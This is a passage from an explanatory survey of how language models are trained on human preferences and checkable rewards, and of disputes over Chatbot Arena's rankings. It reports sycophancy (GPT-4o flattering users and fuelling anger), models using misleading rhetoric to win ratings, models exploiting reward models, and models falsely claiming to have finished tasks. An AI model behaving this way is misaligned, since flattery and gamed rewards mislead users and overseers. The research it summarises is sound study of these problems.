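The 2024 experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But it is poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect, because accuracy improved when the model had enough information to find the right answer. The danger is probably greatest on tasks where the model is unreliable and judges cannot easily check its answers.

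*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating for user satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The experiment did not measure how many people believed the responses.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

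On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, after user trials had gone well. The update reached all users the next day. OpenAI's fullest account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). As well as flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users can favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment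 and did not measure how much each change had contributed.

These ratings come from the person being flattered, unlike most of the comparisons discussed so far. A labeller who compares two replies to a stranger's business plan has no stake in the plan, but the user who wrote it does.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good, but none specifically measured sycophancy |
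| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back a model that did well on the other checks. It released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

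Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users volunteer to test models earlier.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would reduce flattery only if users eventually became dissatisfied with being flattered.

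### What agreeable replies do to users

In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people received advice about personal conflicts from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

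The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict and that person's possible perspective significantly less often, which may explain the first effect. The researchers measured people's intentions, not whether they later made peace, and repairing a relationship is not always the right choice. But a company that judged the two models by ratings, trust and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic one, whatever its effect on users' relationships.

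Such experiments are useful because many researchers measure sycophancy only from a model's replies. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the field and found five main ways of defining and measuring sycophancy, but no evaluation of how people perceived the replies. A reply that a researcher counts as flattery may seem polite to its reader.

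### Correcting votes for style and position

Arena can't ask voters to ignore style, but it can estimate how much style affects their choices and subtract that effect. It calls this style control. The method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c × (x_A − x_B))

Here x measures a feature of the reply, such as its length or formatting, and c measures how much that feature helps win votes. The computer fits c together with all the models' scores. It can separate the feature's effect from the scores because the same model's replies vary in length and formatting from one battle to the next.

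Suppose model A's replies are usually 200 words longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of the votes. Without the extra term, A leads by 0.41, or about 70 points on Arena's scale. If votes across the whole site show that 200 extra words add 0.20 to a model's lead, A's corrected lead is 0.21, or about 36 points. A would be expected to win about 55% of the votes if the replies were equally long.

This correction treats the whole average effect of length as bias. If longer replies win partly because they contain more useful information, a model loses credit for that information too. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong, because a chatbot has to communicate well. A clearly organised explanation can be more useful than a jumbled one with the same facts. Arena is more worried that good presentation may hide mistakes.

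In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct two other biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since March, the site had turned 10% of its ordinary conversations with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left, and also models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias before counting these votes in its rankings for text, images, search and documents.

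These corrections are easier to justify than style control. The side of the screen a reply appears on has nothing to do with its quality. A reply that matches the earlier conversation may be pleasant to read, but without a correction, developers whose models people already used often would have had an advantage.

### Checking the facts

Style control cannot detect false claims, which even a short, plain reply can contain. In July 2026, Arena therefore began to check facts directly, adding an optional ranking that combines people's votes with the results of an audit.

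Arena takes random battles and uses software to extract individual claims from both replies. It keeps claims that someone could check on the web, such as a president's age, and leaves out opinions and fiction. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with carefully verified answers. If p_A and p_B are the average probabilities for the two replies, the first reply receives this share of a factuality vote:

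σ((p_A − p_B) / T)

T is a constant that makes factuality votes vary as much as human ones. If T were 0.1, for example, a reply that averaged 95% would get 73% of the vote against one that averaged 85%. If only one reply makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false. A chatbot that makes no factual claims can therefore never lose a factuality vote, though it will usually lose human ones.

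The combined ranking finds the scores that minimise:

(1 − w) × error in predicting human votes + w × error in predicting factuality votes

Arena sets w at 25% by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that this is high enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while reflecting what people prefer. At 100%, a reply consisting of a single true sentence would beat a detailed, helpful reply that was 90% true.

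The audit covered more than 2 million claims:

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | more than 1.3 million | more than 700,000 |
| Average claims per reply | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

These rates mean an average of two false claims for every three text replies. Some replies contain several, so fewer than two-thirds contain any. Claims about law and government were the least accurate, and those about mathematics were among the most accurate.

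Human preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that ranked highest by votes lost points as the weight on factuality rose. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's lost or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

Even if votes and accuracy were unrelated, adding accuracy to the ranking would lower the top models' scores, because the models with the most votes would have only about average accuracy. The fall among top models therefore does not show that voters reward false claims. The weak positive correlation means that voters slightly favour accurate models, but also that a developer who trains for votes can't count on its models becoming more accurate. Nearly every developer's models had risen in human preference over time, but only OpenAI's had also steadily improved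 in factuality.

### Can AI check the facts?

The audit's checking agents are fallible too. If a false claim is common on the web, the chatbot may have learned it there and the agents may find it confirmed there. Researchers had also found that AI judges can favour models related to them, which could account for some of the differences between developers. Arena's adjustment makes the probabilities right on average for claims like those in its verified set, but can't guarantee that they are equally reliable for every developer or subject.

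Arena answers that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. Voters are a weak alternative, since most have little time and often ask about subjects they don't know. The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment missed most errors even though they were told to look things up. An imperfect AI checker could still improve on that, though having independent experts check a sample of its verdicts would show by how much.

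Arena also describes its fact-checking as pedantic, since a small error can count against an otherwise excellent answer. The audit would miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because a reply that praises a reckless plan or encourages someone to stay angry with a friend may contain no factual claim to check.

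## 2025: the dispute over the public leaderboard's fairness and stability

By early 2025, a high rank on Arena was very valuable to AI developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. Developers therefore had a strong reason to build models whose answers Arena's voters would prefer.

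### Llama 4's two rankings

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Malik (2025) pointed out in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* that the model on Arena was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, and that it differed from the released version. Users soon noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

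Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025), behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Digital Watch, *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*).

Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles behind the dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that Meta had customised the model to win human preference, and promised to update its own rules. Meta had not completely hidden the difference, since the model's name included the word "Experimental", but many users assumed that the model they could download had placed second.

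In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so the problem extended beyond the vote-based leaderboard.

### Many private versions and one published score

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They examined data from about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. The team began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

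The researchers' main complaint was about private testing. A developer could put unreleased models on the site under codenames, collect votes and withdraw any it didn't want to release. To find out who was doing this, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic labs. Models sometimes misidentify their developer, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found another 16 Meta models on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images.

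Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model exaggerates its quality, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each with a true score of 1,200 and about 1,200 votes. Chance variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215. In Arena's text ranking of September 2026, first and tenth place were also 15 points apart.

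The table shows how many points luck alone would add on average, if opponents are evenly matched and their own scores are already well known.

| Equally good versions tested | With 1,200 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 23 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

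### How large is the advantage?

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but it doesn't resolve the complaint, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

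LMArena had a stronger case on how much testing several versions raises the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in a simulation, although elsewhere it gives about 50 points for twenty versions. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation, so the result did not measure anything on Arena. With ten equally good versions, luck would add 100 points only if each had about 30 votes. LMArena's estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

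Arena also argued that new votes soon remove the advantage. If the published version in the example gets another 1,200 votes, those votes will on average give a score of 1,200, and the combined score will fall from 1,215 to about 1,208. But at the time, Arena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The launch score, which was likely to attract the most attention, could therefore depend largely on the votes that had led the developer to choose that version.

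In practice, a developer's versions usually differ, and the one with the highest score may be the one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that a company with one submission has to choose its version without these scores, so a weaker family of models can rank above a stronger one. The two sides also mean different things by "best". Arena's voters liked the experimental Maverick, but Meta released a different model.

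### Was private testing a secret?

Singh and colleagues called private testing of many versions an unstated policy. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. Those rules, which LMSYS published, allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately, but did not mention testing several versions of a model at once. After the criticism, Arena promised to state explicitly that this was allowed.

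Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested a model privately before their study, for which it submitted four versions to the main site. It is unclear how many smaller developers knew before the study that they could test models privately.

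In its first response, Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, because a company could still test dozens of models and release the highest scorer. He wanted a note beside each leading model saying how many versions its developer had tested and how the others scored.

### Unequal access to votes and requests

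A developer whose models appear often on Arena learns more about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about categories, since the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

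The large companies' share had several causes. They had more models on the site, and Arena, which says it favours the best models, showed some of theirs far more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. A company that ran its own model also saw every request the site sent to that model, while a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving it.

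These requests are useful because some of them recur. Among the single-turn conversations that Cohere received, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Counting close paraphrases raised the figure to 9%.

### The 112% gain

To measure how much this data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same number of examples, varying only the share that came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each version's replies with those of Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

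| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the experiment used a static test and an AI judge, with no human votes, and so did not support any claim about gains on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to quoting 112% as a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose the test, ArenaHard, because its rankings of models correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but the correlation may be weaker for a model trained on Arena's data.

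The experiment still shows that training on examples from Arena can greatly improve a model's replies to similar requests, while its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stays about the same or falls slightly. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting, but Arena's founders said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The disagreement depends on whether the preferences of Arena's voters are the right goal, which more evidence can't settle.

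### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than proprietary ones. A retired model's score reflects the requests users made while it was active. If users later ask for more programming help, a retired model that is good at programming does not benefit.

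Arena began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In the same document, the company promised to start releasing all the votes behind the public ranking in July, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By the end of April 2026, the policy no longer included this promise and said only that Arena releases a fraction of its data.

Arena's 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a model scored on the leaderboard before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

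Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. Arena first proposed this only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The broader rule should remove most of the advantage from scores that were high by chance.

Developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not require them to disclose how many they tested or what the other versions scored. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for every score to be permanent. Arena also still gives developers data from conversations with their unreleased models to help them improve the models.

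### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, the order at the top can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* by estimating how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removing the most influential votes and fitting the Bradley-Terry scores again. Their method may miss some rankings that a few votes could change, but it reports a change only when the new fit confirms it.

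The table shows how few results the researchers had to remove to change who came first in several rankings.

| Ranking | Source of results | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

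The top two models on Chatbot Arena in this dataset were both versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

Arena's confidence intervals can still be correct despite this result. Suppose a leading model has 5,000 votes against a mixture of opponents, which gives its score a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns a very low probability to a loss against a far weaker model, so one such loss lowers the score by about 0.17 points, more than a loss to an equal would. Removing two such losses raises the score by about a third of a point, enough to reverse the order of two models a quarter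 of a point apart. With margins of 11 points, though, that gap was already too small to show which model was better.

The researchers also searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would rarely change it, and a confidence interval is meant to account for that kind of chance variation.

Rankings based on confidence intervals can be fragile too. In some of the rankings Huang and colleagues tested, one model held first place alone until they removed a small share of the votes. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness, because a few votes can make two barely separate intervals overlap. Arena now gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst places it could hold given all the models' confidence intervals, which makes near-ties easier to see.

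Huang and colleagues think MT-bench was more robust because experts judged the replies to carefully designed questions. MT-bench also included only six models, so the leader may simply have been further ahead.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

When asked about conflicts of interest in 2024, LMSYS said that only unconditional gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits funded the site. Arena has since become a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million in a round led by the investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, IT之家 reports.

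Arena also sells detailed evaluations to the developers it ranks. Constantin notes that this income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use the service, so Arena has to keep them buying. In March 2026 TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

Arena's main defence is that voters decide the scores without knowing which model wrote which reply. It has published its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the results. Once Arena starts testing a released model, the developer can't stop the test or block publication of the score. Arena also weights the votes so that showing a model more often does not raise its score.

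These safeguards make it hard to alter a result secretly, but Arena still makes decisions that affect its customers. It chooses which models to retire, which biases to correct and how much weight to give factual accuracy in its combined ranking. The choice of weight moves some companies' models up and others' down, so even a reasonable default has commercial consequences. Outsiders can recalculate the published scores, but they can't see the private tests or what paying customers learn from their reports.

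Arena launched its paid service in September 2025, months after *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, so the paper is not evidence that companies bought better treatment. The potential conflict of interest has grown since then, because Arena now judges whether its customers' models can be trusted. When it announced its latest funding, it said the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use. It has added a ranking of how often models take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished a task.

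### Is it harder to game votes than a public test?

A developer can easily cheat on a public test by training a model on the published answers. Arena has no answer key, but people can manipulate its ranking by casting false votes. Work cited by Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred such votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the ranking, and that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote a reply. The attacker also has to get past Arena's defences, which include bot detection and a limit on votes from each internet address. An attacker who votes only when a particular model appears would need about 15,000 battles to cast 300 votes for it if it appears in 2% of them. Singh and colleagues note that a developer may find manipulation easier, because Arena tells it when testing begins and which codename its model has.

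Testing many versions privately is safer because Arena allows it and the public supplies the votes. But the developer has to build the versions, and any points it gains by luck disappear as new votes arrive.

Training a model to suit voters' tastes takes more work than having it memorise a test, but the advantage can last much longer because new votes come from people who tend to like the same things. Style control can remove the part of the advantage that comes from length and formatting, but not the part that comes from a friendlier tone or more flattering replies. A model trained this way does get better at winning short comparisons on Arena, whereas a model that has memorised a test has gained no new ability.

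## 2024 onwards: training on answers that can be checked

A program can check some answers without relying on human preferences, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a stored number or by running code against its tests. From 2024 developers made such checks a central part of training, and kept human preferences mainly for requests with no single right answer.

### Why developers returned to fixed checks

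People are poor judges of difficult technical work. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, programming students who had ten minutes to judge each program accepted nearly half of the trained model's incorrect ones. Readers can also miss when a reply breaks a simple requirement. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a reply to a request for the length of a pen. The reply had to contain the letter e 14 times and states that it does, but it contains 15. Few labellers would count the letters, but a program can do so instantly.

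Training on hard problems also produces too many answers for people to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Checking them by hand at ten minutes each would take nearly 900,000 hours.

Developers had usually avoided having people judge every answer by training a reward model on a sample of human judgements, but the models trained against it learn to exploit its errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had seen this happen in large-scale training and so used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

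Developers lose little by giving up comparisons on tasks with checkable answers. Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that models learned about as much from good examples as from comparisons when answers were simply right or wrong.

### How a check becomes a reward

Lambert and colleagues named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It keeps the KL penalty from RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program:

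R(x, y) = v(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here v is 10 if the program finds the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't, and π_start is the model before this stage of training. Researchers had already used checked answers to make models better at mathematics. Tülu 3 extended the method to several kinds of task and made it the last stage in training a general assistant.

The training set contained about 30,000 requests. Half were mathematics problems from two public collections, GSM8K and the harder MATH. For GSM8K, the program took the last number in the reply and compared it with the stored answer. The other half were instructions with a requirement that a program could test, such as a set number of paragraphs.

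Before this stage, the model had learned from example answers and then from preference comparisons, most of them made by an AI judge. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Test | After example answers | After preference training | After training on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
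| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Preference training produced most of the improvement, even in mathematics. Training on checkable answers added one to three points on the skills it targeted and hardly changed the average score. It helped more in the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, whose MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3. The training problems came from the same collections as the test problems, so these gains don't show how much the models improved at other kinds of mathematics.

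Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the result of the check. This made the results noisier, and the check alone worked better on GSM8K.

### DeepSeek's larger experiment

DeepSeek relied on checks much more heavily. It started R1-Zero from a model trained only to predict text and gave it no example solutions to imitate. Its researchers thought human solutions might limit what the model could discover, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work or change their minds.

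The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by matching the final answer or running tests on the code. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between set markers, but neither part scored the reasoning itself.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese competition that took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain that score.

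The model's solutions became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as the model went back over its work more often. It wasn't directly rewarded for rethinking, but solutions in which it caught an error were more likely to end with the right answer, so training reinforced the habit.

This ability came partly from the base model, whose training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce some good solutions, and training with the checks made them more common.

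### How 16 answers become a training signal

For each problem, DeepSeek drew 16 answers from the current policy and graded each against the rest of the group:

signal = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the required format. The format reward is the same for every answer, so it cancels out. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets a signal of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

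| Correct answers out of 16 | Signal for each correct answer | Signal for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A correct answer has a large effect on training when most of its group is wrong, but a group has no effect if its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, only about 15% of groups will contain a correct answer. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes. Training on human comparisons had the same limitation in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where people saw no good play to prefer until the agent had imitated a human player.

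The signal applies to the whole answer, so if a solution contains a false step that doesn't affect the result, training reinforces that step too.

DeepSeek also restricted the policy's movement far less than developers had in RLHF. It gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty did not tie the policy to its starting point. Allowing this much movement would be dangerous with a learned reward model, which has to extrapolate as outputs become less familiar, but a program that compares a numerical answer with the correct one works equally well however unusual the solution is.

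### The preferences that DeepSeek kept

R1-Zero was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages. R1 first imitated a few thousand readable, conversational solutions, then trained on problems whose answers could be checked. In the third stage, it imitated about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. The last stage combined checks with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

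DeepSeek used its earlier model, V3, instead of people to choose between the answers used to train the helpfulness model. V3 compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The company also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. It trained the safety model without comparisons, on 106,000 requests with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

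The table shows how R1's scores changed. An AI judge compares answers in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

| Test | First imitation | Training on checks | Second imitation | Checks and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training only on answers that could be checked raised the AIME score by 15 points but had a mixed effect on the two preference tests. In the last stage of training, the preference scores rose by about 25 and 17 points, while the AIME score barely changed. Better mathematical reasoning therefore did not make the model's ordinary answers much more appealing, and DeepSeek had to train for that separately.

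The ArenaHard result calls for some caution, because DeepSeek had used that test's prompt format when it asked V3 to compare answers. But R1 also shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google on Arena, which ranks models by human votes, a week after its release and after Arena's correction for style.

DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. When it used this reward for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Researchers had measured this kind of over-optimisation since 2020, and the result supported the company's decision to keep learned rewards out of most of the training.

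One of R1's rewards used a formula to promote readability, which usually depends on taste. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded it for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people found the reasoning easier to read.

### AI comparisons guided by written principles

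No program can check whether a refusal is tactful or advice is considerate. Instead of collecting a human comparison for every such judgement, developers can write down what they want and have a language model apply it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) tested replacing crowdworkers' judgements of harm with about ten written principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's earlier assistant often avoided controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

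The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers can repeat this several times with different principles before training a model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge chooses the one that better follows a principle. These choices are used to train a reward model, and the rest of the training works like RLHF.

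The researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both kinds of comparison. Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants preferred the new one to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm. The researchers had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the test partly measured the quality the researchers had set out to improve.

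Written principles are easier to inspect than labels, because anyone can read ten principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise what a model would learn from them. Principles are also easier to change, since a developer can edit a sentence and have the AI judge compare the answers again. However, the outcome depends on how the judge interprets that sentence. If the judge has a bias, for example towards answers that resemble its own, the principles may not remove it.

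Anthropic still uses the approach. In January 2026 it published a much fuller version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which anyone may reuse without permission. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to create examples and rank responses. The new version relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

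### Rubrics as rewards

A constitution applies to every request. A rubric can list what a good answer to one particular request should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into training rewards at the company Scale AI. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

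Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

A rubric for a letter of condolence might have these four criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important, optional and "pitfall" items:

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
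|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dead man's name correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Mentions something particular about him | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Offers practical help | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids telling the reader how to grieve | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

Letter A is correct but impersonal, and letter B gets the name wrong. Most bereaved readers would surely object more to B, but both letters receive the same reward. Weights like these are hard to set well. In the experiments, showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark gave the best results.

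The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which doctors wrote the rubrics.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with an expert answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without an expert answer | 32.0% |
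| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from an expert answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric, which drew on expert knowledge, beat the simple overall mark by 12 points. A rubric written without an expert answer gained about 8 points, as did showing the judge an expert answer without a rubric. A rubric that a model wrote from an expert answer worked about as well as one written by doctors, which could save them a great deal of time. A fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, worked worse than rubrics written for each request.

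The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as judge in both training and testing, so the test could miss errors in its judging that the trained model had learned to exploit. Rubric training also raised scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on the overall mark. Those questions have fixed answers, so the judge's biases can't explain that gain.

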